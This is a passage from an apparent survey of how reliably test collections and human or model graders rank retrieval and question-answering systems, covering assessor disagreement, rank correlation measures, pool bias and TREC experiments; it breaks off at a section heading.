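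Collecting more prompts barely improves a comparison between systems graded by separate panels. With unlimited prompts, the variance under separate panels falls only to 0.104 and the chance of ordering the systems correctly rises only to 82%, while the crossed design becomes practically certain to order them correctly. Adding graders helps, but separate panels would need 130 per system to match five in the crossed design. Having the new panel grade the old model's answers again would take far less work.

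The crossed design does well partly because the variance for taste is small. If that variance were 0.25, the same as for severity, instead of 0.01, the chance of the right order would fall to 81% even with every grader scoring both systems, because crossing protects a ranking against harsh graders but not against graders who prefer one system's style. Measuring how large these effects are in practice requires experiments that re-rate model outputs.

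The table also shows that re-judging can't detect the effect of the choice of prompts. New graders bring their own severity, preferences and mistakes, but they score the same answers to the same prompts, so the 0.010 from system-by-prompt effects is common to both rankings and can't make them differ. Voorhees's tau of 0.938 between assessors is likewise no evidence of how the ranking would change with a different set of topics.

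### Documents that two systems share

Shared labels give a search evaluation a second protection. When two systems retrieve the same document, a mistake in its label affects both.

Suppose two systems have seven of their first ten documents in common. If the assessor wrongly rejects one of the seven, both systems' precision at 10 falls by 0.1 and the gap between them stays the same. Only mistakes about the other three documents in each list can change the gap. If mistakes are independent and equally likely for every document, they add only 30% as much variance to the gap as they would if the lists had no documents in common. With average precision, the effects of a mistake about a shared document usually cancel only partly, because the two systems may rank the document differently.

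TREC runs often retrieve the same documents. In TREC-8, the average pooled document was in the top 100 of about four of the 71 pooled runs.

In the variance model, shared labels make the two systems' residuals correlated. If the correlation is r, the residual term becomes 2(1 − r)(residual variance)/n. With r = 0.7 in the worked example, the crossed design would rank the two systems correctly 99% of the time instead of 97%. Two language models rarely write the same answer, so an error in grading one model's answer usually doesn't affect the other model's score.

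In 2007, Trotman and Jenkinson tested what happens when several people divide up the documents for one topic. They worked with INEX, an evaluation programme for structured document search, where judging a topic took about seven hours. For each of 15 topics, three to five people judged every document in the pool, which held 98 documents on average. Trotman and Jenkinson then made 10,000 artificial judgment sets by mixing the assessors' judgments within each topic.

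*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports a mean Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.986 between the resulting system rankings and those from a single assessor. Severity no longer cancels exactly when assessors divide the documents, since a lenient assessor may happen to judge more of one system's documents. But it seems to be enough for a stable ranking that the documents are divided without regard to which system found them, and that each document still has the same label for every system.

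### Why random errors mostly average out

A little algebra explains how rankings can survive the very low overlaps between assessors. Take one assessor's labels as the truth. Suppose a second assessor rejects a fraction q1 of the truly relevant documents and accepts a fraction q0 of the others, whichever system retrieved them. A system with true precision P then has an expected measured precision of

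P(1 − q1) + (1 − P)q0 = q0 + (1 − q0 − q1)P.

Disagreement therefore multiplies the gap between any two systems by the same factor, (1 − q0 − q1). This factor is positive as long as the second assessor accepts relevant documents more readily than irrelevant ones, so the order of the systems stays the same on average.

From the TREC-4 data, extrapolated to the whole pool, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates that the first new assessor rejected 49% of the documents the topic's author had accepted and accepted 5% of those the author had rejected. The factor is then 0.46. If the topic author's labels put two systems 0.10 apart in precision, the new assessor's labels put them about 0.046 apart on average, with the same system ahead.

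However, disagreement has shrunk the gap by more than half, so chance variation in individual labels can reverse it more easily. Precision at 10 over 50 topics uses 500 labels for each system, so much of this variation averages out, and a large gap is likely to survive. The gap may not survive when two systems are nearly equal or when there are only eight topics.

### Simulated assessors

Real assessors make mistakes in recognisable patterns. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, simulated several of these patterns on data from TREC's Million Query track, which judged few documents per topic across very many topics. They were worried about crowdsourcing, where nobody supervises the judges.

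Their simulated assessors included an optimist, who accepts too much, and a pessimist, who accepts too little. An unenthusiastic assessor rejects everything or alternates between yes and no, and a fatigued one gets worse with time. The assessor they called Markovian is influenced by the previous decision. There is some basis for this in the track's records, where assessors accepted 22% of documents that followed an accepted one and 18% of those that followed a rejected one.

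Carterette and Soboroff found that averages were robust but that assessor errors could strongly affect system rankings. The direction of the error mattered most. "Conservative" assessors, who reject too many documents, left the rankings stable, while "liberal" ones, who accept too many, disrupted them.

The rarity of relevant documents explains much of this. In an average TREC-7 pool, 93 of 1,611 documents are relevant. A conservative assessor who wrongly rejects 20% of the relevant documents still leaves about 74, all correctly labeled. A liberal assessor who wrongly accepts 20% of the other 1,518 adds about 304, so three quarters of the documents labeled relevant are mistakes. Average precision rewards systems for retrieving any document labeled relevant, so the ranking then depends heavily on which systems retrieved the mislabeled ones.

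In the Million Query track, the scoring method increased the effect of such mistakes. Assessors judged only a sample of documents, and the method gave each judged document a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. A document with a 1-in-50 chance therefore counted as 50 documents, so wrongly judging it relevant added 50 to the estimated number of relevant documents.

Carterette and Soboroff suggested having other people judge doubtful documents again, rather than training assessors to be pessimists. A document would count as relevant only if two out of two judges, or two out of three, accepted it. That would guard against false acceptances but would miss some relevant documents, which may be a poor trade-off in a legal or medical search.

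Strictness probably isn't an advantage in every kind of grading, because the advantage depends on most items being bad. Where graders pass most answers, as they might with a strong model and easy prompts, false rejections would outnumber false acceptances at equal error rates, and excessive strictness could do more damage than excessive leniency.

In *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015) distinguish real differences of opinion between assessors from mistakes, such as those caused by unclear instructions. They replace each label with the estimated probability that a random user would find the document relevant, given that label. If 60% of users would find a document relevant when it is labelled "relevant", and 10% when it is labelled "not relevant", the documents count as 0.6 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

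With yes-or-no labels, this correction can't change a ranking by precision, by the same algebra as before. It applies the same formula to every system's score, and the higher precision stays higher. With several grades it can change the order, because it alters how much a top grade counts relative to a middling one. Demeester and colleagues had found that assessors disagreed especially often about the top grades, so the relative weights deserve some care.

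### Errors that favour one kind of system

The algebra above assumes that an assessor's mistakes fall on all systems at the same rate. If the rates differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose system A has a true precision of 0.6 and system B 0.5, and the assessor wrongly rejects half of A's relevant documents but only 30% of B's. With no false acceptances, the measured values are 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, so B now ranks above A. Adding topics would not correct this error, and would make people more confident in the wrong order.

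Adding assessors helps when their preferences differ, since one person's liking for system A can offset another's for B, but not when they all share the same preference. If every grader on a panel is impressed by long, confident answers, the average over a hundred graders will still favour a model that writes them. The variance formulas don't account for this shared preference because they assume that preferences average to zero.

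*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) formally states a similar condition for language models that grade other models' outputs. It ranks these judges by how closely their ratings match human ones. A lemma shows that errors in the human ratings leave the order of two judges unchanged if they shift the ratings in the same direction as the difference between the judges, but can reverse it if they shift the ratings in the opposite direction.

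The paper's own experiments satisfy the condition by construction, because they create the competing judges by adding random noise unrelated to the human errors. The same limitation applies to Carterette and Soboroff, whose simulated assessors, including the liberal ones, changed labels without regard to which systems had retrieved the documents. Simulations of this kind can show that random errors are fairly harmless, but they don't test whether real assessors make errors that way.

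*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found that the chance of disagreement about a document depends strongly on how highly the systems rank it. Among documents the first assessor had accepted, that chance differed by a factor of almost two between high-ranked and low-ranked documents. The relationship was even stronger among documents the first assessor had rejected.

The study then simulated second assessors in two ways, with 1,000 judgment sets for each. One version changed labels at a fixed rate, and the other let the rate depend on the document's rank. The rank-based version predicted the systems' absolute scores much better, but its system rankings were less stable. One hypothesis is that similar systems reinforce each other. If many of them rank the same document highly, the simulation is more likely to label it relevant, which raises all their scores. Part of the instability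 may also come from the way the simulation summarises ranks.

Language models used as assessors could produce a stronger version of the same effect. Soboroff argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that retrieving documents and judging them are the same problem, because both involve predicting relevance. If he is right, a language model that judges and a language model that ranks will probably make some of the same mistakes, and systems that resemble the judge will rank higher than they should. Human assessors have preferences too. Some models did much worse when Parry and colleagues replaced the 2019 labels, which looks like a grader-by-system effect, although the overall ranking held.

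### The choice of topics

System-by-prompt effects would remain even if assessors were perfect, because systems differ in which topics they handle well. Researchers measure how much this matters by keeping the labels fixed and varying the topics.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees (2000) compared nine retrieval methods on 21 sets of queries from TREC-8. For each pair of methods, they counted how often each one outscored the other by at least a small threshold. They took the more frequent winner to be the better method and counted the other's wins as errors.

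Buckley and Voorhees concluded that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better. The average error rate for precision at 30 was about twice that for average precision. For precision at 10, they recommended using many more than 50 queries or requiring a very large difference before calling one method better.

In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) asked how likely another set of topics of the same size is to lead to a different conclusion. They had 50 topics and each comparison needed two separate sets, so they calculated error rates directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated for larger ones. The rates were higher than they had expected. It took about 50 topics for a difference of 0.05 in the average score to reliably identify the better system.

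The variance model shows how such error rates depend on the number of topics and the size of the gap. The table below gives the calculated probability that the mean difference in average precision between two systems has the wrong sign, assuming that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across topics.

| True gap in MAP | 25 topics | 50 topics | 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 32% | 25% |
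| 0.03 | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Comparing two sets of topics gives a higher error rate because chance affects both. If the true gap between two systems is 0.03, two separate sets of 25 topics would rank them in different orders about 27% of the time.

The reliability of a difference between two runs depends on how consistent it is across topics, as well as on its size. Three runs from TREC-8 had MAP scores of 0.281, 0.324 and 0.373, so the two gaps are nearly equal. The middle run beat the lowest fairly consistently across the topics, and a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of 0.001. The highest run, which had human help with the searching, was much better than the middle run on some topics but notably worse on 10 of the 50. Although this gap is slightly larger, its p-value is 0.036.

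Sanderson and Zobel found in 2005 that a t-test was much more reliable than a large percentage difference, and they thought earlier work had overestimated the errors of significance tests. They also questioned the preference for average precision over precision at 10. Average precision is more stable for a given number of topics, but it needs far more judgments per topic, and they argued that assessors' time would be better spent judging more topics in less depth.

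They supported significance tests but warned that with 25 topics or fewer, even a significant difference might not hold elsewhere. Voorhees later used larger topic sets and occasionally found two systems that differed significantly on each of two sets, but in opposite directions.

Estimates of how many topics are enough have varied widely. Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, in *A few good topics*, trace them back to Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen, who wrote in 1976 that fewer than 75 requests were of little use and that 1,000 were sometimes necessary. In 1998 Zobel found that one set of 25 topics predicted relative performance on another 25 reasonably well. In 2008 Webber and colleagues used an analysis of statistical power to estimate that 150 were needed. Much of the conflict goes away once people specify how small a difference they want to detect, because fifty topics are plenty for telling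 a good system from a bad one but too few for ordering the best five.

### What Kendall's tau conceals

Roitero and colleagues report that the average tau between a ranking based on some of the topics and one based on all 50 reaches 0.8 with 22 topics. Those 22 topics are among the 50, which raises the correlation.

More seriously, easily separated pairs dominate the average. For example, 20 systems might fall into four tiers of five, with gaps between tiers so wide that any assessor would order the tiers correctly, while the order within each tier is pure chance. Of the 190 pairs, 150 join systems from different tiers and never change order. Each of the other 40 has an even chance of being reversed, so about 20 will be. Tau is then about 1 − 2 × 20/190, or 0.79, even though the evaluation contains no information about the order within a tier.

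With ten tiers of two systems each, the same calculation gives a tau of about 0.95. The ranking then separates each system from every other except its closest rival. Random labels in Palotti's medical collection reached 0.60, which shows that the easy pairs can be ranked correctly without reading the documents.

A tau of 0.9 can mean very different things depending on which systems took part. Adding very weak systems raises tau without improving the judgments. In a field of 129 runs, a high tau comes mostly from pairs whose order would be obvious without an evaluation. This matters for language models because a buyer is usually choosing among a few leading ones with similar scores.

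In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees reports both tau and the largest drop in rank by any run. In one comparison, tau was 0.961 but one run fell seven places; in another, tau was 0.937 and a run fell eleven places.

### A measure that gives the top more weight

In 2008, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson proposed an alternative to Kendall's tau that penalises changes near the top of the ranking more heavily. They called it the AP correlation, or tau-AP, because it works like average precision. Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation*, explain both measures as random experiments.

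For Kendall's tau, pick two systems at random and check whether the two rankings disagree about their order. Tau is 1 minus twice the probability of disagreement. For tau-AP, treat one ranking as the truth and the other as an estimate. Pick any system in the estimate except the first, then pick one of the systems above it, and check whether the true ranking reverses them. For m systems,

tau-AP = 1 − (2/(m − 1)) × the sum, over positions i from 2 to m, of (systems wrongly placed above position i)/(i − 1).

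The division by i − 1 gives the top its extra weight. The system in second place has only one system above it, so a mistake there counts in full. The system in fifth place has four above it, and a single mistake among them counts a quarter. If the true order of five systems is V, W, X, Y, Z, exchanging two neighbours has these effects:

| Exchange | Tau | Tau-AP |
|---|---|---|
| V and W | 0.8 | 0.5 |
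| W and X | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Y and Z | 0.8 | 0.875 |

Tau-AP is better suited to a reader who mainly wants to know which system is best. It still ignores the size of the differences in score, so swapping two nearly identical leaders lowers the coefficient as much as swapping two leaders that are far apart. Its value can also depend on which of the two rankings is treated as the truth.

### The probability of a swap

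For a particular pair of systems, the swap probability is the chance that the one with the higher observed average is really the worse. Urbano and Marrero estimate it from the difference between the two systems' scores on each of n topics. If these differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the estimate is the probability that a t-distributed variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below −√n × d/s.

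For the three TREC-8 runs above, this is essentially the one-sided p-value, so the estimated swap probability is about 0.1% for the lower two runs and 3.6% for the upper two. Reporting the swap probability for each pair is much more informative than reporting a single tau. These probabilities also give the expected tau between the observed ranking and the true one, which is 1 minus twice their average over all pairs.

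Another method does not use the normal distribution. It draws n topics at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean difference. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the estimate is the share of means that are negative.

Urbano and Marrero tested these and two other estimators on 30,000 simulated collections modelled on TREC-6, TREC-7 and TREC-8. The estimates of tau were off by an average of about 0.035 with 50 topics and 0.065 with 10. They tended to be slightly too high, especially with few topics. Urbano and Marrero left out the lowest-scoring quarter of the runs, a common precaution against faulty systems that also removes many of the easy pairs.

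These estimates account only for the choice of topics and take the labels as given. This may do little harm in a crossed design with many assessors, but it can be badly misleading with separate panels. In the worked example, an analyst who looked only at the variation across the 200 prompts would estimate the standard deviation of the difference at about 0.15, when it is really 0.35. With an observed gap of 0.3, the analyst would report a swap probability of about 2%, but including the graders' severity and tastes raises it to about 20%. Resampling accounts for these grader effects only if it draws graders as well as prompts, and with five graders per system even that gives only a rough estimate.

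## Experiments that test pools on systems left out of them

Re-judging experiments change the labels of documents that assessors have already read, but most documents in a large collection have no label. TREC counts these as not relevant. This rule does little harm to the pooled runs, because an assessor has read everything in their top ranks. It can do more harm to a system built later, because any relevant documents it finds that no pooled run found will count as not relevant.

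According to *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020), a collection is reusable if it can reliably rank runs that took no part in building it. Voorhees distinguishes reusability from fairness to the systems that did take part. A judgment set can be fair to every participant in one year's TREC and still be unfair to a new system.

### Leaving out one team

Nobody can test a pool on systems that don't exist yet, so researchers treat an existing system as if it were new. Their usual procedure is the leave-out-uniques test:

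1. Pick a team and list its unique relevant documents, meaning those that no other team's runs brought into the pool.
2. Remove these documents from the judgment set. They now count as not relevant, as they would if the team had stayed away.
3. Score the runs again with the reduced judgment set.
4. Compare the team's new scores and ranks with the old ones, then restore the labels and repeat for the next team.

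In the earlier pooling example with three small runs, documents d1, d2 and d5 were relevant, and only run C had d5 among its first three. If run C had been left out, nobody would have read d5.

| Run | Average precision, all labels | Average precision, d5 unjudged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Run C falls from second place to last. It loses credit for its best document, while the other two runs score higher because there is one fewer known relevant document to find.

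Real pools contain far more runs, so losing one usually matters much less. Zobel tested this in 1998 by leaving out one run at a time on several early TREC collections. *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment* (Soboroff, 2010) reports that the average run lost 2.2% of its score in TREC-3 and 0.5% in TREC-5, measured by a version of average precision. The losses were much larger for topics with many known relevant documents. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports that some differences in TREC-3 were as large as 19%.

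Zobel concluded that the relative performance of systems was reliable, but that TREC had probably missed many relevant documents. Estimates of recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, were therefore too high. According to a summary of the study on TREC's website, the missing documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics. This helps to reconcile the two conclusions, because gaps that affect all systems at the same rate, like an assessor's wrong rejections, mostly don't change the systems' order.

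Leaving out a single run makes the test too easy, because a team's runs tend to retrieve the same documents and its other runs will supply most of what is missing. Later versions of the test therefore leave out all of a team's runs. Soboroff reports that on TREC-8 this lowered MAP by 0.78% on average. The largest loss was 9.9%, for a manual run, and no automatic run lost more than 3.85%. The documents that only manual runs had found improved the pool for later users.

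Some collections do badly on this test. In 2001 TREC built a large Arabic collection with 25 topics, a pool depth of 70 and only ten participating groups. Nine of the 28 runs lost more than 10% of their MAP. For seven topics, a single group had found more than half of the relevant documents. The organisers suspected that the main causes were the small number of groups and the variety of their methods. Only nine groups took part the following year, yet just one run lost more than 5%. Systems had matured by then and there were twice as many topics, but nobody established what caused the improvement.

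A poor result on this test reveals a real problem, but a good result doesn't rule one out. As Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin point out, the test relies on the runs that were available when the collection was built. If those runs all miss the same relevant documents, leaving one team out can't reveal the omission.

### A collection that outgrew its pool

In 2007 Chris Buckley and three colleagues, including Soboroff and Voorhees, described how one odd run exposed such a gap. The collection, AQUAINT, held about a million news articles. TREC had already used the 50 topics with an older collection half the size. Fifty runs each contributed their top 55 documents to the pool, which the organisers expected to be good because the runs were unusually varied.

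A company called Sabir Research had submitted a run that searched the new collection with terms from the older one instead of relying on the words of the topics. For each topic, it used the 250 most frequent terms in the documents that assessors had judged relevant in the older collection. The run put 2,750 documents into the pools, and 405 of them were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. That proportion was the highest for any run in the main TREC collections. Without those documents, the run's MAP would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266.

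The runs that contribute many unique documents are usually among the best, but Sabir's was only slightly above the median. Buckley and colleagues measured how often the words of a topic's title appeared in its relevant documents. An average title word appeared in 59% of the relevant documents in the older collection and 72% in AQUAINT, and the figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. An average title word appeared in only 53% of Sabir's unique documents.

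Their explanation is that most search systems rank documents containing words from the topic title first, and a larger collection has more of these. Suppose a system returns 60 documents with the title words, followed by 20 relevant ones that use other words. A pool of depth 100 reaches all 80. If the collection becomes four times larger with the same mix, the system returns 240 documents with the title words first, and the pool reaches none of the 80 relevant documents that follow. Voorhees says the original pool depth was large enough to get past this "swell", while a constant depth in a growing collection is not. Making the pools proportionally deeper would cost too much.

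Buckley and colleagues suspected the same bias in TREC's "terabyte" collections, which held about 25 million web pages. When they left out one team at a time on the 2005 collection, scores fell by an average of only 3.9%. But most of the runs searched with the title words alone, so they probably missed the same kinds of document. Soboroff compared two pools of depth 100 and found that many relevant documents entered the terabyte pools at much deeper ranks than in TREC-8, so others probably lay below the cut-off. This evidence is circumstantial, because no run like Sabir's took part.

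The bias mostly works against new systems. If a new system beats the old runs on such a collection, researchers can usually trust the result, since unread documents could only have lowered its score. If it does badly, they can't tell whether it is poor or just unusual, and they may drop a promising method.

### Neural systems on a collection from 1999

Many researchers expected TREC's old collections to fail at evaluating neural search systems, which can match a query to a document that uses different words. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested this on TREC-8 by having people read the documents that neural systems found.

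The experiment added five runs. Two used word matching, one with plain BM25 and one with BM25 plus RM3, which adds terms from the first results to the query. The other three used neural models: monoBERT, which reorders BM25's results; TCT-ColBERT, which turns queries and documents into vectors and finds the documents closest to the query; and uniCOIL, which learns how much weight to give each word. The new pools took the top 50 documents from these runs and from 52 of the TREC-8 runs that had never contributed to a pool.

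That left 3,842 documents without a label. TREC assessors judged them without knowing which system had found which document. The original assessors were no longer available, so the new ones first looked through the old labels to see how their predecessors had interpreted each topic. They judged 158 of the documents, or 4%, relevant, and found no relevant documents for 18 of the 50 topics. The original judgment set had 4,728 relevant documents, so these 158 added about 3%.

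| New run | MAP, original labels | MAP, expanded labels | Rank, original | Rank, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.2515 | 0.2497 | 76 | 74 |
| BM25 with RM3 | 0.2750 | 0.2721 | 50 | 50 |
| monoBERT | 0.2728 | 0.2721 | 52 | 51 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.2209 | 0.2198 | 96 | 96 |
| uniCOIL | 0.2343 | 0.2325 | 85 | 84 |

The rankings of all 134 runs under the two sets of labels had a tau of 0.9933 for MAP and 0.9991 for precision at 10. These values are weak evidence about the five new runs, because only 655 of the 8,911 pairs of runs, about 7%, include a new run. Even if the old labels had put every one of those pairs in the wrong order, tau could still have been 0.85. The ranks in the table are much better evidence, and they show that no new run moved more than two places.

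Rankings on individual topics were less stable. On topic 432, monoBERT rose 53 places when the new labels were added, although its average precision increased only from 0.002 to 0.019. Most automatic runs did so badly on that topic that this small gain moved monoBERT past dozens of them.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin also tested how much the TREC-8 collection depended on its manual runs. They removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed, and checked whether the new pools would have found them. The new pools recovered fewer than 100, half of them through TCT-ColBERT. The neural models found relevant documents that the older automatic systems had missed, but far fewer than the manual runs had. The MAP rankings with and without the 1,131 documents, almost a fifth of all the relevant ones, still had a tau of 0.98. The manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed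 on top without these documents, and the automatic runs had retrieved few of them anyway.

The experiment's main weakness is that its neural systems weren't very good. They were trained on web passages and not adapted to TREC-8's documents, and two of the three did worse than plain BM25. A stronger system might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin accept this but think serious unfairness is unlikely, because a system would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on many topics. They limit their conclusion to TREC-8 and collections built in a similar way.

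Shallower pools gave less stable rankings in 2020, when TREC quickly built a collection of research articles about COVID-19. Voorhees rescored the first round's runs after a second round of judging added more labels. Tau between the two rankings was about 0.95 for both MAP and precision at 5, but one run moved 19 places on MAP and one moved 33 places on precision at 5.

### Too many relevant documents

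The Deep Learning track, whose 2019 collection Parry and colleagues later re-judged, aimed to build reusable collections with much less judging. Assessors read the top ten documents from each run, and a program then used their labels to suggest other documents likely to be relevant. In 2020 Voorhees called the resulting collections fair and "probably (?)" reusable.

*Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that the track then changed its documents, increasing the passage collection from 8.8 million to 138 million and the document collection from 3.2 million to 11.9 million. The number of relevant items grew too, while NIST's budget for assessors stayed about the same. In the document task, assessors found an average of about 144 relevant documents per query and clearly hadn't found them all. One participating group noticed that the share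 of judged documents that were relevant fell much more slowly down the rankings than it had the year before. This suggests that many more relevant documents lay just below the point where judging stopped.

Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too many Relevants*, concluded that the collection wasn't reusable. They also considered measures that depend on recall unreliable, even for the systems that had helped to build the collection, because the total number of relevant documents was unknown. Measures based on the first few results don't depend on that total, but on this collection, too many systems reached the maximum score on too many topics. In the document task, one run put a relevant document first for all 57 queries, and even a BM25 baseline had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.84. Scores on measures that use the relevance grades were further below the maximum, with nDCG@10 ranging from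 about 0.5 to 0.74.

The leave-out-uniques test did not help detect unread relevant documents, because it measures changes in scores. If a topic has hundreds of relevant documents and every system's top ten results are all relevant, removing a few labels may barely change the scores. The collection can then appear sound even though assessors have not read most of its relevant documents.

For 2022 the organisers chose topics with fewer answers (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*). Assessors read up to 100 passages for each candidate query and dropped the query if none or at least half were relevant. They kept judging the rest, and a query normally qualified only once they had read at least 150 passages and found more than three relevant ones, with fewer than 40% relevant overall. This left 76 queries. The organisers also merged near-identical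 passages and stopped judging whole documents separately, which let them use the entire judging budget for passages.

Craswell and colleagues were more confident that this collection could be reused, but it leaves out questions with many answers, even though people ask such questions. Leaving them out may also have affected the results. In the passage task, the best run built on a pretrained language model beat the best traditional run by 125% on nDCG@10, compared with 36% in 2021. The organisers think that harder queries may be part of the reason.

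A high share of relevant documents among those judged doesn't always indicate a problem. For some topics in the COVID-19 collection, almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant, yet stability tests found nothing wrong. Voorhees suggests several reasons, including that assessors had read about 1% of the collection for some topics, a very large share by TREC's standards.

The TREC-8 collection from 1999 is still usable, but the 2021 track's collection failed almost immediately. TREC-8 had deep pools, varied runs that included skilled manual searches, and topics whose writers had checked in advance that relevant documents would be fairly scarce. Only about 5% of the documents its assessors read were relevant. The 2021 track had shallow pools and far more relevant documents than its assessors could read, and about three quarters of its runs used pretrained language models. Deep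 judging, varied runs and a manageable number of relevant documents all seem necessary for a reusable collection, but we can't tell how much each contributes from two collections that differ in so many ways.

### Scoring with missing judgments

Another approach is to accept that labels are missing and change the scoring. Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure called bpref in 2004. It ignores unjudged documents instead of counting them as not relevant, and checks whether a system ranks the known relevant documents above the known non-relevant ones. With R known relevant documents and N known non-relevant ones,

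bpref = (1/R) × the sum, over the relevant documents retrieved, of 1 − (non-relevant documents ranked above it)/min(R, N).

The count of non-relevant documents is capped at min(R, N), so no term is negative. In the small example with d5 unjudged, d1 and d2 are relevant and d3 and d4 are not. Run C returns d5, d2, d4 and d8. It gets full credit for d2, because no document known to be non-relevant is above it, and nothing for d1, which it missed. Returning d5 no longer lowers its score, but can't raise it either. Run C's bpref is 0.5, compared with an average precision of 0.25, but it still ranks last because run A scores 1 and run B 0.75.

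Bpref therefore assumes that the judged documents are a fair sample of all the documents that matter. If assessors have mostly read documents containing the title words, bpref will favour systems that retrieve such documents. On the terabyte collections, bpref and MAP ranked the systems almost identically. This at first reassured the organisers, but both measures used the same labels and could easily share the same bias. Bpref also has no judgments to count when every item is new, as with freshly written answers.

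Inferred average precision uses a random sample of the pool to estimate the average precision that judging the whole pool would give. Suppose a relevant document is at rank 10 and all nine documents above it are in the pool, but assessors have read only three of them and judged two relevant. The method estimates that two thirds of the nine, or six, are relevant. Precision at rank 10 is then (6 + 1)/10, or 0.7. In practice the method also adds a small correction for ranks with few judged documents, and later versions sample some ranks more heavily and weight the labels to compensate.

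This works for the pooled systems because their documents are selected for labeling at random. It doesn't help a new system whose documents were never in the pool, since the basic method counts those documents as not relevant. Voorhees describes such methods as "Fair, but may be less reusable" and warns that the quality of the estimates varies widely with how the sample is drawn.

Bandit methods look for relevant documents by favouring runs that have recently produced some, which can bias the judgment set towards those runs. On one topic with 324 relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its first 100 results. The method kept selecting documents from that run, which ended up supplying a third of the relevant documents in the judgment set, to the disadvantage of other runs. Voorhees considers bias much worse than incompleteness, and a small, fair judgment set always preferable to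 a larger one that may be biased.

The 2021 Deep Learning track had a second set of labels besides NIST's. Crowd workers had marked a few good answers per query, but only web pages from the older collection could have these labels. Those pages made up about 23% of the new document collection, yet they filled around 72% of the first ten places in some runs. The systems behind those runs seem to have learned from their training data to prefer old pages. The runs did very well on the crowd workers' labels but weren't the best on NIST's, and the rankings of runs from the two sets of labels had a tau of only 0.43. When Craswell and colleagues removed the newer pages from both the runs and NIST's labels, tau rose to 0.56.

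Researchers have also begun to use language models to fill in missing judgments. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) removes all of one team's systems from the pool, uses a language model to judge the documents that lose their labels, and compares the resulting ranking with the original. Unlike bpref, this method can credit a new system for a relevant document that no person has read. But Soboroff's objection to using language models as assessors applies here too.

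## Question-answering trials: judging answers that have no document identifier

TREC can reuse relevance labels because they belong to documents with permanent identifiers. In 1999 it also began to evaluate systems that answer a question with a short piece of text, which has no identifier. Grading language models is more like these trials than like document search. NIST found that the system rankings remained stable when the assessors changed, but that nobody could reliably reuse the judgments.

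### The TREC-8 trial

*Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) describes the TREC-8 question-answering track, the first large trial of this kind, which had 198 questions with short factual answers. For each question, a system could return up to five ranked answers. Each answer was a string of at most 50 or 250 bytes, depending on the run, with the identifier of its source document.

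NIST scored 41 runs by mean reciprocal rank. A NIST slide on the judging gives an average of about 192 strings per question. The assessors had two hours of training, including four practice questions with made-up answers. Three of them independently judged the answers to each question.

The assessors disagreed for understandable reasons. When the question was when French revolutionaries stormed the Bastille, some accepted "July 14" or "1789" alone, and others wanted the full date. When it was where the Taj Mahal is, they split over answers that pointed to the casino of that name in Atlantic City. The mean overlap among the three assessors was 0.641, about twice the 0.30 among the three TREC-4 assessors who judged documents. Even so, more than a third of the strings that at least one assessor accepted were rejected by another.

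NIST settled the disagreements to produce an adjudicated set of labels for the official scores. It also built many sets that used only one assessor's labels for each question, as Voorhees had done for TREC-4. According to another NIST slide, the mean tau between two rankings among 1,000 single-assessor sets was 0.963, so about 15 of the 820 pairs of runs changed order. The mean tau between a single-assessor ranking and the adjudicated one was 0.956, or about 18 pairs, so one assessor per question would have been enough to rank the runs.

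Some of those pairs differed so much that almost any assessor's judgments would have put them in the same order. The ranking mixed 50-byte runs with 250-byte runs, which had more room to include the answer. In NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), a team from Southern Methodist University reports 55.5% for its short answers and 64.5% for its long ones, while another team's run scored 0.281.

The result is still more reassuring for model grading than the document experiments, because the systems shared so few labels. *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (Breck, Burger and colleagues, 2000) reports 37,927 judged answers in the question-answering track, of which 35,684 (94%) were different strings. The ranking held even though a mistake in judging one string rarely affected two systems equally.

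The systems shared an assessor, so someone who insisted on the full date of the fall of the Bastille could do so for all 41 runs. Short factual answers also come in only a few kinds, so an assessor often faces the same decision for two different strings. One standard is harder to apply to long answers because they have less in common.

### Why the labels could not be reused

If a 42nd system answers the Bastille question with "Tuesday, 14 July 1789" and no earlier run returned exactly that string, the judgment set has no label for it.

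TREC counts unjudged documents as not relevant, but that rule makes no sense for answer strings. Nearly every string a new system returns is unjudged, including the correct ones, so the rule would give almost any new system a score close to zero.

A program can't ignore small differences between strings either. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, points out that answers have no "canonical answer form" comparable to a document's identifier, and that no algorithm of the time could tell whether a small change in wording mattered. Even capitalization can matter. Breck and colleagues recount that the TREC assessors accepted "China" as the biggest producer of tungsten but not "china".

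### Answer patterns

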